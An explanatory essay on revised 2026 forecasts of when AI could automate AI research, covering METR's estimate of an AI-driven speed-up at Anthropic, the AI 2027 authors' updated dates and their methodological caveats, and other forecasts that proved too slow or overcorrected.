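The forecasts changed abruptly in November. After 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR's researchers estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the increase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given a probability below 4% to a speed-up that large by November.

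The AI 2027 authors all now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% probability that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

These dates do not depend on a singularity. If progress continues in a straight line at its recent pace, Lifland and colleagues get July or September 2027, depending on whether they allow for uncertainty about the model's parameters. Extrapolating uplift gives mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from running the full model and keeping only the simulated histories that match the 1.7-fold speed-up. That step is questionable because it assumes the model's parameters need unusual values, when a result that was very unlikely under the model could also mean the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached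 no firm conclusion.

The evidence is also hard to check. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important data, saying they could help competitors. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when the data include models Anthropic has not released. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the same blogger sees a somewhat less than even chance that AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027, and worries that some people have overreacted to a single report.

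### Forecasts that were too slow

Several other recent forecasts of AI progress were too slow. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that coding agents had improved faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. According to thezvi, METR's team did not expect to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. thezvi thinks the finding should have surprised people less, because six weeks earlier the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 had already put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

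Cotra's forecast shows that the correction can also go too far. In January 2026 she predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance of more than 40 hours. By March, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, she thought this forecast was much too conservative. METR's figure in November was 27 hours, close to her original estimate, although the tasks had changed.

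A steady exponential that is steeper than people expected also makes their forecasts too slow, so such errors are not evidence for a hyperbola. *AI 2027*, which did assume acceleration, was somewhat too fast for its first 16 months. In August 2026 its authors judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the pace it had described. In November they said reality was five months ahead of the forecast, but only in how much AI was speeding up research, which they had to infer from one company's partly secret data.
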